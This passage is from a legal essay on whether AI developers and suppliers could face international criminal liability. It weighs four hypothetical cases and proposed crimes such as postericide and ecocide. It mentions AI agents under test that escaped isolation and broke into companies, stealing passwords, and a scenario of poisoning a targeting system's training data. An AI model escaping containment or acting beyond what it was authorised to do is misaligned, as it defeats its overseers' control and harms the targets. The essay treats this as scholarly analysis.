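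War crimes are more promising, but they require a link to an armed conflict. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025), an earlier version of the December policy, sets out the court's test. The conflict must have played a substantial part in the accused's ability or decision to commit the crime, in the crime's purpose, or in how he committed it. He must have known the facts that made the situation an armed conflict, but he need not have wanted to help either side.

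The Hugging Face incident fails this test because it had no connection to a war. Even in wartime, a break-in of that kind might not count as an attack. The prosecutor's office accepts that a computer operation is an attack if it kills, injures or causes physical damage, or could have done so. It took no position in the draft on operations that merely stop a computer from working, or on whether data alone can be a civilian "object". Copying files and stealing passwords does less damage than disabling a computer or destroying data.

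### Can a dangerous release be an attack on civilians?

Crimes against humanity can occur in peacetime, so they are the natural charge when there is no war. They require an "attack", which Article 7 defines as a course of conduct in which people repeatedly commit acts such as murder or persecution against civilians, in pursuit of a state's or an organisation's policy. The attack need not involve soldiers. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor gives the example of hackers who corrupt aircraft navigation systems and crash several planes. A small operation can also count if it is part of a larger attack.

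A company could probably be the "organisation". In a 2010 decision on the violence after Kenya's 2007 election, ICC judges held by majority that an organisation need not resemble a state, with Judge Hans-Peter Kaul dissenting. Under the later test that the prosecutor's office quotes, a group qualifies if it has enough resources, means and capacity to carry out the attack. The office sees no reason in principle to exclude corporations. A large AI developer has ample resources, so arguing that it is an ordinary business would be a weak defence.

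Releasing a model is much harder to classify as an attack. The attack must be "directed against" civilians, which ICC judges have taken to mean that civilians are its main target and not incidental victims. In case C, where a company ignores internal warnings and a group then uses its model to kill thousands, the company directed its product at customers. The company also has not committed murder, because the Statute requires the killer to intend to cause death or know that death will follow in the ordinary course of events.

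In case C, the group that used the model killed thousands of civilians according to a plan, so it may well have carried out an attack under an organisational policy. The killers could therefore be perpetrators of a crime against humanity. The prosecution would then have to show that somebody at the company was their accomplice, and a general warning that criminals might misuse a model falls far short of knowledge that this group planned this massacre.

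A prosecutor might also argue that the company's policy was to do nothing. Ordinarily, under the Elements of Crimes, which the ICC's member states adopted to help judges interpret the Statute, a state or organisation must actively promote or encourage the attack. A note in the Elements adds that a policy may in exceptional circumstances consist of a deliberate failure to act, but only if the failure is "consciously aimed at encouraging such attack". Judges may not infer such a policy from inaction alone.

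The note could apply to a company that saw a militia using its model to plan massacres and left the account open because it wanted the militia to succeed, but it would not apply to one that released a model prematurely to beat a competitor. Ignoring warnings may be strong evidence of recklessness, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted to encourage an attack.

### Four scenarios about soldiers, spies and programmers

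Coco's article in *International Law Studies* applies the existing rules to four hypothetical people. All four work for a state and none is a commercial developer, but together their cases show how the law treats someone who acts through an AI system.

In the first scenario, a cyberwarfare specialist secretly alters the data used to train an enemy's targeting system, so that it mistakes hospitals and shelters for military targets. Unaware of the change, the enemy bombs them, as the specialist intended. If corrupting the data counts as an "attack", Coco would treat the specialist as the direct perpetrator of a war crime, because using the AI system as his tool was much like pulling a trigger.

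In the second scenario, a general sends an autonomous weapon into a city although he knows it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and it destroys a school. He did not want this, so his guilt depends on whether recklessness is enough. The Yugoslav tribunal accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians, but the ICC normally requires intent and knowledge.

The third person is a software engineer at an intelligence agency. She writes a social media algorithm designed to spread posts inciting violence against a minority, knowing that persecution will get worse. Riots and organised attacks follow. Coco thinks she may be guilty of instigating the crimes even if she has no contact with the attackers. The prosecution would have to show that the algorithm substantially influenced them. If they had already decided to commit the crimes, she did not instigate them. Internal messages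 and design choices could provide the evidence.

In the last scenario, an intelligence officer oversees a surveillance system that flags people by ethnicity and religion. He recognises that the government could misuse it, and the government later uses it to round people up. He has assisted a possible crime of persecution without necessarily wanting it to happen. His guilt depends on whether the court requires a purpose of assisting the crime or only knowledge.

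Coco concludes that the existing rules work well where people deliberately use AI to commit or assist crimes, so a programmer can be liable even if she is far from the battlefield. The rules work less well as systems become more autonomous, because it is harder to prove that anyone intended or foresaw the result. A programmer who merely tested a system badly will usually escape liability, since negligence is generally not enough for a war crime. Coco suggests that states consider adapting the rules, where necessary by accepting a lower mental element. His conclusion is more cautious than Hassan and Osman's.

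Some scholars hope to close this gap with joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine from the Yugoslav tribunal. In its widest form, people who share a criminal plan are also liable for crimes outside the plan if those crimes were a natural and foreseeable result of it. Developers would then be liable for some of their systems' unexpected actions. Coco is unpersuaded because the doctrine still requires a criminal plan and a crime committed by a human being. Many developers finish their work years before anyone uses the system and share no plan with its users. The doctrine is also absent from the Rome Statute, and ICC judges have avoided it.

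Another difficulty is that many people contribute to an AI system. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that targeting mistakes are likely to come from a series of linked human and machine errors, which are increasingly difficult to separate. An engineer who made one of twenty such errors would be hard to prosecute for a war crime. Prosecution is less difficult when someone in charge knew what the system was doing and chose to continue.

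### Whether an accomplice must want to help

Article 25(3)(c) may be the most important part of the Statute for a company that supplies an army, because it requires an accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The developer in case B keeps supplying a model to an armed force that he knows is committing atrocities, but he may care only about the contract. On Coco's reading, he is liable as an accomplice only if he intends to assist the crime, though he need not share the killers' state of mind.

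The temporary tribunals were less demanding, requiring only that the accomplice knew he was assisting a crime and that his help had a substantial effect on it. The Special Court for Sierra Leone applied this test to Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, who had supplied arms and other help to rebels known for mutilating civilians. Its appeal judges upheld his conviction and fifty-year sentence in 2013. Under the same test, the developer in case B would face a serious risk of conviction.

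Even under the knowledge test, suppliers can argue that they were helping a war and not its crimes. The Yugoslav tribunal accepted a similar argument in February 2013, when it acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's former chief of staff, who had sent extensive aid to the Bosnian Serb army while it was committing atrocities. The appeal judges required proof that he had specifically directed the aid towards the crimes. The Sierra Leone court rejected that requirement later that year, and a different panel of the Yugoslav tribunal did the same in January 2014. The defence is therefore weak in those courts, but their decisions do not bind the ICC.

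A prosecutor at the ICC could argue that purpose differs from motive. A driver who takes robbers to a bank for a fee wants the money, but his purpose in driving is still to get them there. Similarly, a developer who tunes a targeting model for a unit that is shooting villagers may have the purpose of making its attacks succeed, even though he does it for payment. The argument is plausible, but the ICC has never tried a commercial supplier, and Article 22 gives the accused the benefit of any ambiguity.

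Article 25(3)(d) can apply even when the purpose requirement is not met. It covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, either to further the group's criminal activity or *knowing* that the group intends to commit the crime. Coco thinks the provision may cover a technology supplier who provides or maintains an AI system for a client while aware that the client plans to use it for crimes.

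In 2014 the ICC convicted the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga under Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute of contributing to an attack on the village of Bogoro, partly because he had helped to obtain and distribute the weapons. The court did not require proof that he wanted the crimes to happen. But Katanga was a local leader closely involved with the attackers, and a software company is unlikely to be so close to its customer.

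The provision has two other conditions. First, the contribution must be significant. In an earlier case, ICC judges worried that without such a threshold, landlords, grocers and even taxpayers who help a criminal group in some way would become international criminals. The model in case B would therefore have to matter to the atrocities. A targeting system might meet this condition, but an office assistant that drafts emails would not. Second, the prosecution must identify a group of people whose common purpose involves the crime. A whole army fighting a lawful war probably would not qualify, but a particular command that has decided to clear out villages could.

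The prosecutor's office expects the provision to be "especially effective" against people who assist cyber-enabled crimes. Rethinking SLIC's *The Easy Way Out* objects that the office gives no clear factual or legal basis for this. The office's only example, cyber operators who help a military unit find its victims, would fit ordinary aiding just as well. The criticism is fair, since the office offered no detailed case of a commercial supplier. However, the knowledge branch removes the element that a charge of aiding is most likely to fail on.

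### Why an AI system is not a subordinate

An executive could also be charged for failing to control others. Under Article 28, superiors can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or report them to the authorities. A military commander is liable if he knew or should have known of the crimes, while a civilian superior must have known of them or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. For a civilian superior, the crimes must also concern activities under his responsibility and control.

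The rule for civilians looks useful against an executive who ignores warnings, and the ICC has already invoked it. According to Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024), the court's warrants against Israel's prime minister and former defence minister allege that they were responsible, as civilian superiors, for attacks on civilians in Gaza. The post suggests that the proceedings could let the court examine AI-enabled warfare, subject to many "ifs".

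Coco gives two reasons against treating AI agents as the executive's subordinates, even though he can give them instructions and shut them down. First, control over a weapon or an algorithm is different in kind from command over people, who can understand an order and refuse it. Second, the subordinate must have committed a crime, which requires a state of mind that the law does not recognise in software. On this reasoning, OpenAI's managers were not the legal superiors of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The managers' human staff were subordinates, but they had not committed a core crime either.

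The same reasoning limits accomplice liability. If an autonomous system does all the harm and no human has the required state of mind, there is no crime for anyone to assist. Lawyers sometimes call this a "hard AI crime", and a few have proposed punishing the AI itself. Coco rejects that proposal as incoherent and impractical, and most specialists agree that responsibility should stay with humans.

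Article 28 could still apply to case B. Suppose engineers keep adjusting a targeting model, knowing that the customer is using it on refugee camps, and the chief executive receives clear reports and does nothing. The engineers might be accomplices, and the chief executive might be liable as their superior. The Yugoslav tribunal accepted that superiors can be liable for subordinates who only assist a crime. However, he would not be liable as a superior for what the soldiers did, because they are not his subordinates.

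The prosecutor's office left much of this open in its draft. It described a range from AI as a mere tool to AI that might one day count as a person, with systems in between whose effects nobody intended or foresaw. The ICCBA, the bar association for lawyers at the ICC, replied that the draft did not sufficiently address semi-autonomous or opaque systems, and asked for more detail on how Articles 25 and 28 would apply to them.

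### Companies that supply AI for targeting

Armed forces already use AI to help choose whom and what to attack. The Israeli army's Lavender system is a well-known example. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, the researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock explains that Lavender scores everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on their likely closeness to militant groups. People above a chosen threshold become targets. The results pass into the schedules of aircraft, artillery or ground troops, which carry out the attacks.

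According to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Palantir's Maven Smart System, running Anthropic's model Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. Batt (2026), who works for the advocacy group Tech Justice Law Project, alleges in *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight* that American forces used Claude to commit war crimes by approving strike targets in bulk without properly reviewing the effect on civilians, and that Anthropic is complicit. No court has made such a finding.

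To bring a charge on an allegation like this, a prosecutor would have to begin with a particular strike, because neither using AI in targeting nor killing civilians in a strike is in itself a war crime. The prosecutor would have to prove that someone in the armed force intentionally attacked civilians, or launched an attack knowing that the harm to them would be clearly excessive. They would then have to show that the model contributed substantially or significantly to that crime, and that a particular person at the company knew enough to be liable. The first step is harder when officers approve targets in a few seconds, because a careless officer may have lacked the intent the crime requires, and if he committed no crime, the supplier did not assist one.

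How much the company knew may depend on how its product works. Van Anraat could ship his chemicals without following how they were used. *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, predicts that suppliers will have to constantly monitor and update many military AI products while they are in use. Some armed forces will also lack the expertise to manage the systems alone. A supplier in that position would find it harder to claim ignorance, and each update after a known atrocity could be a new act of assistance.

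A lawsuit in San Francisco shows that a developer's control over a deployed model can be disputed. Anthropic sued the US Department of Defense after the department labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to allow the use of its model for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. By Batt's account, the department argued that AI developers keep "privileged access" to their models after deployment because the models need constant tuning. Anthropic denied that it could alter a model once the military had deployed it. The lawsuit is not about war crimes, but a criminal court would need to settle the same factual question.

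The ICRC post on providers of AI targeting systems treats their liability as a question of corporate complicity. This is the right approach because such a provider seldom launches an attack itself, so its liability will nearly always depend on someone else's crime.

Campaigners have applied the same theory to governments. The New Republic's *ICC Urged to Investigate Trump and Rubio for Aiding Israel's Crimes* reports that the group Democracy for the Arab World Now asked the ICC to prosecute the American president and secretary of state for aiding crimes in Gaza, partly by supplying bombs. Anyone can send the prosecutor such a request, so it is not evidence of guilt. But if the ICC ever brought such a case, its ruling on the purpose requirement would also matter to AI suppliers.

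### The four test cases

Case B is the strongest because the most difficult elements are already present. Human beings in an armed force are committing atrocities, and the developer knows it. The atrocities may be war crimes if they take place in an armed conflict, and crimes against humanity if they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The defence would focus on whether the developer had the necessary purpose, whether the model made a real difference, and who at the company knew what.

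In case C the killers may have committed a core crime, but the company's staff probably did not know of the group or its plan. If the staff learned of the plan and kept the service running, case C would look much more like case B, and the result could change.

Case A fails because nobody attacked a civilian population and there was no armed conflict. National hacking law is a better fit, despite the difficulties over intent.

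A prosecution in case D, the training run with a 10% chance of human extinction, would fail whatever the laboratory's leaders were thinking, because training a model is not one of the acts that the Statute prohibits. It is not an attack on civilians, it has no link to a war, it is not aimed at a protected group, and no state is using force. The lack of victims would not by itself rule out liability, since some crimes in the Statute require none. A soldier who deliberately launches an attack on civilians commits a war crime even if the shell misses, and public incitement to genocide is a crime even if nobody acts on it.

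A charge of attempt would not help, because the accused must have begun to carry out one of the crimes listed in the Rome Statute. A prosecutor with a signed memo in which a developer's leaders accepted a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone could still have no crime to charge under the statute.

| Case | Genocide | Crimes against humanity | War crimes | Aggression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Agents under test break into companies | Fails: no act against a protected group | Fails: no attack on civilians | Fails: no link to an armed conflict | Fails: no use of force by a state |
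| **B.** Developer knowingly supplies a force committing atrocities | Might succeed if the force means to destroy a protected group and the developer knows it | Might succeed if the atrocities are part of a widespread or systematic attack; purpose or knowledge is in dispute | Strongest charge if there is an armed conflict; purpose under Article 25(3)(c), or a significant contribution to a criminal group under 25(3)(d), is in dispute | Fails: the developer does not direct a state |
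| **C.** Group kills thousands with a model released despite warnings | Probably fails: even if the killers have the special intent, the staff do not know of it | Killers may be guilty; the case against staff probably fails on knowledge of the group's plan | Fails without an armed conflict; otherwise probably fails on knowledge | Fails: the developer does not direct a state |
| **D.** Training run with a 10% chance of extinction, no harm yet | Fails: no act against a protected group | Fails: no attack on civilians | Fails: no armed conflict | Fails: no use of force by a state |

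## The view that recklessly endangering humanity should be a new international crime

The training run in case D, with its 10% chance of human extinction, falls outside all four core crimes. Some scholars consider this a defect in the law and have proposed new crimes to correct it. Postericide would be deliberately or recklessly endangering humanity's survival, and omnicide would be deliberately destroying humanity. The ICC's member states are considering neither, but they do have a proposal before them to make ecocide, the destruction of the environment, a fifth core crime. The proposal's text could be adapted to AI.

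### McKinnon's case for postericide

In *Endangering Humanity*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) defines postericide as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Her main concern is climate change. In one of her two examples, a president takes the United States out of the Paris climate agreement. In the other, a company cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, then goes bankrupt, and temperatures rise sharply. Like an AI developer, this company builds a powerful technology with private money while no regulator is equipped to deal with it.

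McKinnon thinks humanity is near extinction when an "extinction mechanism" is at work, meaning a process that would wipe out humanity if it continued. In her view, a small population does not always amount to near extinction, and humanity can be near extinction even when the end is not imminent. A person commits postericide by starting an extinction mechanism or making an existing one worse.

McKinnon argues that near extinction concerns criminal law because it threatens human security, which covers freedom from violence and secure access to food, health care and other basic goods. Security extends over time, because being safe today is worth little to someone who cannot expect to be safe tomorrow. An extinction mechanism therefore harms people alive now, and those born later, even if humanity survives. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that a war killing everyone would be far worse than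 one killing 99% of people, because it would also destroy everything humanity might still achieve. McKinnon doesn't rely on arguments of this kind, since international criminal law does not exist to protect future progress.

McKinnon next argues that international criminal law should protect this interest, using two theories of what that law is for. According to the philosophers Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman, it protects basic rights when a state commits or permits widespread or systematic violations of them. A danger to everyone's security is widespread. Antony Duff sees a criminal trial as a way for a community to call its members to account, and for international crimes that community is humankind. On his theory, someone who endangers all human beings should answer to all of them.

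A third theory, Larry May's, is harder to reconcile with McKinnon's proposed crime of postericide. May thinks international crimes normally target people as members of a group, such as an ethnic minority, whereas postericide endangers people simply as human beings. McKinnon replies that the group requirement is the weakest part of May's theory. This is persuasive as moral philosophy, but the requirement resembles the existing definition of genocide, so recognizing postericide would require states to accept a real change in the law.

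McKinnon's summary of her paper adds that the conduct must be "systematic", but her full definition omits the word. She expects that only large organisations, such as states and multinational companies, could ordinarily act on the necessary scale. Their conduct would probably be systematic even if one person performed the final act. International courts try only individuals, so they would need a rule for deciding which members of the organisation are responsible, and McKinnon does not give one in the paper.

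The phrase "fit to bring about" refers to a type of conduct. McKinnon compares it to drunk driving, where the prosecutor must prove that the driver's blood alcohol was over the limit but not that the particular journey was dangerous. For postericide, the prosecutor would have to show that the accused engaged in a type of conduct that creates or worsens an extinction mechanism.

Recklessness is enough for criminal liability because a person can wrong others without aiming to hurt them. Following Duff, McKinnon distinguishes attacking people, which requires the aim of hurting them, from endangering them. A reckless person knows that the danger is impermissible and goes ahead anyway. Many national legal systems punish reckless endangerment, and she thinks international law should sometimes do the same.

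### How likely must extinction be?

McKinnon does not set a minimum probability. She adopts three conditions from the philosopher Henry Shue, who argues that when all three hold, we should stop worrying about the exact odds:

- The possible loss is massive.
- The loss is likely enough to take seriously, because we understand well how it would happen and the conditions for it are building up.
- Prevention would not cost too much, given the size of the loss and the other demands on our resources.

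Climate change fits these conditions fairly well. Physicists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet, and they can measure the gases accumulating.

AI fits them less well, partly because we have far less evidence or reliable theory about its dangers than about environmental catastrophes. McKinnon herself says this of a list of technological dangers that includes AI, nanotechnology, synthetic biology and particle-physics experiments. Her only other mention of AI is a thought experiment in which a benign AI system keeps a tiny human population reproducing safely, which she uses to show that small numbers alone do not amount to near extinction.

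If nobody understands well how AI would cause extinction, Shue's second condition is not met. An advocate of the new crime could answer that the Hugging Face incident partly explains how, since agents escaped isolation and cooperated in an attack that nobody had ordered. But extinction would require far more than losing control of agents for a few days, and a court would want to know what else would have to happen.

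The third condition is also open to dispute. McKinnon sets aside the downsides of prevention, but an AI developer would argue that stopping work could deprive the world of new medicines and great wealth.

### Humankind as the victim

The English word "humanity" can mean the quality of being humane (*Menschlichkeit* in German) or all human beings together (*Menschheit*). Crimes against humanity are named for the first meaning, because their victims, who are particular civilians, are treated inhumanely. Postericide would protect humanity in the second sense.

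Treaties have recognised interests of humankind as a whole for decades. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty describes the exploration of space as the "province of all mankind". Under the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, the deep seabed is the "common heritage of mankind", and an international authority manages its minerals on mankind's behalf. It would be odd for the law to recognise these interests and not humankind's interest in survival.

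Two court opinions on climate change from 2025 also make it easier to argue that humankind has a legal interest in its own survival. The legal scholar Rosemary Mwanza, in comments for the ICC Forum website, notes that the International Court of Justice described the duty to prevent significant environmental harm as protecting present and future generations. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised a right to a healthy climate that belongs partly to humanity collectively. Both opinions concern the duties of states, and neither makes endangering humanity a crime.

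### Why omnicide would miss a careless developer

A 2021 proposal would create a separate treaty against omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity. The argument for it is that omnicide is not properly described as genocide or a crime against humanity, and that new technologies could soon allow many governments and private groups to commit it alone.

The treaty would cover a cult that engineers a virus to kill everyone, or a programmer who instructs an AI system to do so. It would not cover case D, because the laboratory's leaders hope that everybody survives. It also would not cover the company in case C, which ignored warnings before a group used its model to kill thousands. Governments might accept such a narrow crime more readily than postericide, but people in the AI industry are usually accused of being willing to risk destroying humanity, and few are accused of wanting to.

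### Ecocide as a model

Ecocide is the most useful model for a drafter because it has a full legal text and covers people who merely take risks. In June 2021 a panel of lawyers convened by the campaign group Stop Ecocide Foundation published a definition for the Rome Statute. Kate Mackintosh, the panel's deputy co-chair, explains in *200 Words to Save the Planet* that the definition contains two tests.

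The first test requires the accused to know of a "substantial likelihood" that his acts will cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment. The second requires the acts to be "unlawful or wanton". An act is unlawful if it breaks national or international law, and wanton if the accused recklessly disregards damage that would be "clearly excessive in relation to the social and economic benefits anticipated".

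The crime would not require any damage to occur. According to Mackintosh, the criminal act is creating a dangerous situation, so the prosecutor would not have to prove that a disaster would not have happened without the accused.

The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024) reproduces the proposal with a commentary, which explains that judges have read the Statute's ordinary mental element as requiring awareness that a consequence is nearly certain. The panel thought this too narrow because people can rarely foresee environmental damage with near certainty, so it chose a standard close to recklessness. The same reasoning applies to AI, since almost nobody claims to be nearly certain of a catastrophe.

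The commentary also explains that the drafters included the weighing of benefits because people need housing, food and energy, and producing them can severely damage the environment. They wanted to exclude activities that are lawful, socially beneficial, carefully run and less harmful than the alternatives.

Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, called for a crime of ecocide in 2019. On 9 September 2024 it formally proposed the panel's text to the ICC's member states, with support from Fiji and Samoa. Progress since then has been slow. Jojo Mehta, who runs the campaign group Stop Ecocide International, told The Brussels Times that the working group responsible for amendments had focused on the crime of aggression in 2025 (*Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court*).

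The ecocide amendment was still formally pending on 20 November 2026, according to Global Voices' *The ongoing efforts to get ecocide recognized at the International Criminal Court* (2026). Adoption needs a two-thirds majority, and the new crime would bind only the states that accept it.

The ICC's member states next meet from 30 November to 7 December 2026. They have more urgent business than ecocide, because on 9 October the United States imposed sanctions on the whole court, as Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) describes. Efforts to criminalise ecocide have made more progress outside the ICC. Global Voices cites campaigners' count of twelve countries with a crime of ecocide or something equivalent, and a European Union directive covers conduct "comparable to ecocide". If states wanted the ICC to adopt a similar crime for AI, they would be starting from an earlier stage than Vanuatu has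 reached with ecocide.

### Case D under an AI version of the clause

A drafter who followed the ecocide text might produce something like this:

> "Endangering humanity" means unlawful or wanton acts in developing, testing or releasing an AI system, by a person who knows that those acts are substantially likely to kill a large part of the human population.

"Wanton" would keep its meaning from the ecocide text, so the prosecutor in case D would first have to prove that the leaders knew of a substantial likelihood of mass death. They believed the chance was 10%, which may or may not count as "substantial". The prosecutor could argue that most people would refuse to board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. The defence could reply that an event with a 10% chance is unlikely in ordinary English, and the Rome Statute resolves ambiguity in favour of the accused. A careful drafter would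 avoid the dispute by choosing another phrase, such as "a real risk".

The prosecutor would then have to show that the training run was unlawful or wanton. If the laboratory had broken a binding safety law, such as California's requirement to follow a published safety framework, the run might be unlawful, in which case the court would not need to weigh any benefits. If the laboratory had obeyed every law, the prosecutor would have to prove that the run was wanton.

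The laboratory's lawyers could then argue from expected value, which means multiplying each outcome by its probability. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Suppose the laboratory also foresees a 90% chance of building a system that prevents 30 million deaths a year, about half the world's total, for thirty years. That amounts to 810 million expected deaths prevented. On these figures, the expected harm is smaller than the expected benefit, so it is not "clearly excessive", and a developer that promised greater benefits would be even harder to convict.

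The prosecutor has several answers. The draft refers to foreseeable benefits, so judges could ignore unsupported promises. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Most importantly, the text can be read as comparing the benefits with the damage itself, without discounting the damage for its low probability. On that reading the laboratory loses, because no benefit can compensate for everyone's death. Under the commentary, judges should consider the risks foreseeable at the time, but it does not specify whether they should discount the damage by its probability.

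Even if the judges rejected the laboratory's figures, they would still have to find that its leaders had *recklessly disregarded* the excessive harm. An executive who sincerely believed his model would end disease would be harder to convict than one who expected only profits, because he could say that he had weighed the danger carefully and judged the risk worth taking.

The clause treats deliberate ignorance inconsistently. According to the commentary, "recklessly disregarded" also covers people who never consider whether the damage would be excessive. But the accused must know that the damage is substantially likely. An executive who avoids reading the safety reports might therefore lack that knowledge and escape liability before the court weighs the damage against the benefits.

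In *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?*, the legal scholar Rachel Killean criticises the benefits test in the original text. She would at least remove the word "clearly" and explore an easier test, such as whether the risk was unjustified. She also suggests prohibiting the worst harms, including the extinction of a species, whatever the benefits. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is a precedent from the law of war, as it prohibits severe, widespread and long-term environmental damage regardless of the military advantage.

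For AI, the equivalent would be a rule that nobody may knowingly run a real risk of human extinction, however great the promised benefits. That would remove the laboratory's best defence in case D. But a court might also convict a laboratory that ran a 1% risk to prevent a 20% one. The drafter would therefore need an exception for genuine attempts to reduce the danger, and many AI companies would claim it.

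| Proposed crime | State of mind | Must harm occur? | Do benefits count? | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postericide | Intent or recklessness | No | Only through the cost of prevention | Fails: thousands of deaths are not near extinction | Covered if the danger meets Shue's conditions |
| Omnicide | Intent | Depends on the treaty's text | No | Fails: the company did not want the deaths | Fails: the leaders want humanity to survive |
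| Ecocide | Knowledge of a substantial likelihood | No | Yes, unless the act is unlawful | Fails unless the attack damages the environment | Doubtful: the danger is mainly to people |
| AI version of ecocide | Knowledge of a substantial likelihood | No | Yes, unless the act is unlawful | Fails unless "a large part" of the population is at risk | Depends on "substantial" and on how judges weigh benefits |

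### Punishing a risk when nobody has been hurt

If the training run in case D ends safely, the leaders will have harmed nobody, and many people would feel uneasy about sending them to prison. The usual reply is that luck should not decide guilt. If two drunk drivers drive equally badly, one may kill a child only because a child happens to be there. A further argument is that a law against causing human extinction is useless unless it applies before the harm, because no court would exist afterwards.

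The Rome Statute punishes unsuccessful incitement to genocide. It also punishes attempts, in which a person takes a substantial step towards a crime but fails for reasons independent of his intentions. In 2021 the ICC convicted the Ugandan rebel commander Dominic Ongwen of crimes that included attempted murder. However, these rules concern people who want the harm. Ongwen's fighters had meant to kill the victims who survived, whereas the laboratory's leaders would be glad if nothing went wrong.

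McKinnon mentions an English rule under which a man can be guilty of attempted rape if he is reckless about whether the victim consents. This rule doesn't close the gap either, because the man still intends the sexual act and is reckless only about the circumstances.

McKinnon finds no precedent in international law for endangerment offences, while Mackintosh writes that liability of this kind "features in other international crimes". The Statute gives Mackintosh some support, because it is a war crime to perform a medical experiment that seriously endangers a prisoner's health, even if he recovers. But the prisoner is a known person in the experimenter's power. No existing core crime punishes someone for exposing the whole world to a risk of harm that he hopes to avoid.

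National law goes much further. McKinnon's examples are drunk driving and the sale of hazardous products. In New York it is a felony to create a grave risk of death recklessly and with "depraved indifference to human life", even if everyone survives. French law punishes anyone who exposes another person to an immediate risk of death or serious injury by deliberately breaking a specific safety rule. In 1993 the English Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of London's Science Museum for exposing the public to a risk of legionnaires' disease from its cooling towers. The prosecution did not have to prove that anybody had breathed in the bacteria.

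These offences work because courts can establish that the danger was real. Governments set the alcohol limit for drivers by studying how often drivers crash at different blood alcohol levels, and scientists know how legionella bacteria spread. Nobody can use past frequencies to estimate the chance that an AI training run will cause human extinction. A legal limit could be based on computing power, which would be easy to measure, but experts already disagree about where to set it.

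The French approach avoids part of this difficulty because the offence depends on breaking a safety rule. An AI offence could similarly punish someone who knowingly tests a dangerous model without the required isolation. Prosecutors could prove that much more easily than a probability of extinction. But the offence would then look like a serious breach of safety regulations, making it harder to argue that it should be classed with genocide.

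### When experts disagree about the odds

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity vary widely. An accused developer could call witnesses who think the danger is negligible, and the judges would have no reliable way to tell whether they or the prosecution's experts were right.

McKinnon replies that we can often tell that conduct has made an outcome more likely without knowing by how much. This is true of speeding, for example. The reply helps less when experts disagree about whether the danger exists at all.

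A better reply for case D is that recklessness depends on what the accused believed. The leaders put the risk at 10%, so they cannot easily excuse themselves by pointing to a more optimistic professor. But their belief proves only their state of mind. If the prosecutor must also show that the run was actually dangerous, experts will disagree about it in court. Otherwise, the law would punish people for continuing work that they wrongly thought was dangerous. Relying on belief would also give laboratories a legal reason not to estimate the risk.

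### A race between developers

Developers can also argue that none of them creates the danger alone. Suppose ten laboratories each run an independent 1% risk of causing extinction. The combined risk is about 9.6%, nearly as high as in case D, but each laboratory can argue that its own 1% is not a "substantial likelihood". Each can add that the other nine would continue if it stopped.

The same difficulty arises with climate change, where the harm comes from many separate decisions. *Filling the Gap* (Suslu, 2025) lists approving a mine, expanding coal production and weakening environmental supervision as examples, each of which can look like routine administration. Decisions to buy more chips or begin a larger training run can look just as routine.

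Advocates of new crimes argue that people could be liable for contributing to a danger that others also cause. McKinnon's definition covers people who make an existing extinction mechanism worse, so a developer need not have started the AI race to be liable. The draft ecocide text includes "cumulative acts or omissions". Mwanza points out that the International Court of Justice held that the many causes of climate change do not release any state from its duty to prevent harm. She thinks criminal law could likewise target substantial contributions to a shared danger.

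A law that covered every small contribution to a danger like climate change would make almost everyone a criminal. McKinnon would not prosecute ordinary people for their everyday emissions. When a reader asked how ecocide could be a crime if everybody is guilty of it, Mackintosh replied that the high threshold of damage would exclude small contributions. Only a few companies train the most powerful AI models, so the main contributors are easier to separate from everyone else than they are with climate change.

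In most criminal trials, the claim that a rival would have done the same is a poor excuse. A shopkeeper who knowingly sells poison to a murderer is guilty even if the shop next door would have sold it. But an AI version of the ecocide text would have judges weigh benefits, so a laboratory could argue that the world is safer if it builds the technology before a less careful competitor does. If judges accepted that argument from one laboratory, every laboratory would make it. A drafter could avoid this by stating that judges should not consider a competitor's likely conduct when weighing benefits.

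The ten laboratories with a 1% risk each are a harder problem. To convict any of their leaders, the law would have to either add the risks together or set the threshold at 1% or lower and treat each laboratory separately. Adding the risks would make a person's guilt depend partly on how many competitors he has. Treating each laboratory separately would be fairer to the accused, but it would require more precision about the risk than anyone can now provide.

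### Would the crime be too vague?

People are entitled to know in advance what the law forbids. An engineer could not tell from the phrase "conduct fit to bring about near extinction" whether her planned work would be legal, and "substantial likelihood" is only slightly more helpful.

Killean raises a similar problem about ecocide and suggests combining a general definition, a list of examples, and a residual category for unanticipated harms. For AI, the list might include continuing to train a model after it has passed a danger limit the company itself set, or testing a model for hacking ability while it is connected to the public internet. Developers could understand and follow such rules.

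The list would quickly become outdated, because the dangerous practices of 2030 may not exist yet. The residual category would cover new practices, but it would also bring back some of the vagueness. The Rome Statute makes a similar compromise for crimes against humanity, whose list ends with other inhumane acts "of a similar character". Judges applying that clause can compare a new cruelty with torture or enslavement, which everyone recognises as terrible, but there are no agreed equivalents for AI yet.

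### Stretching the law of atrocities

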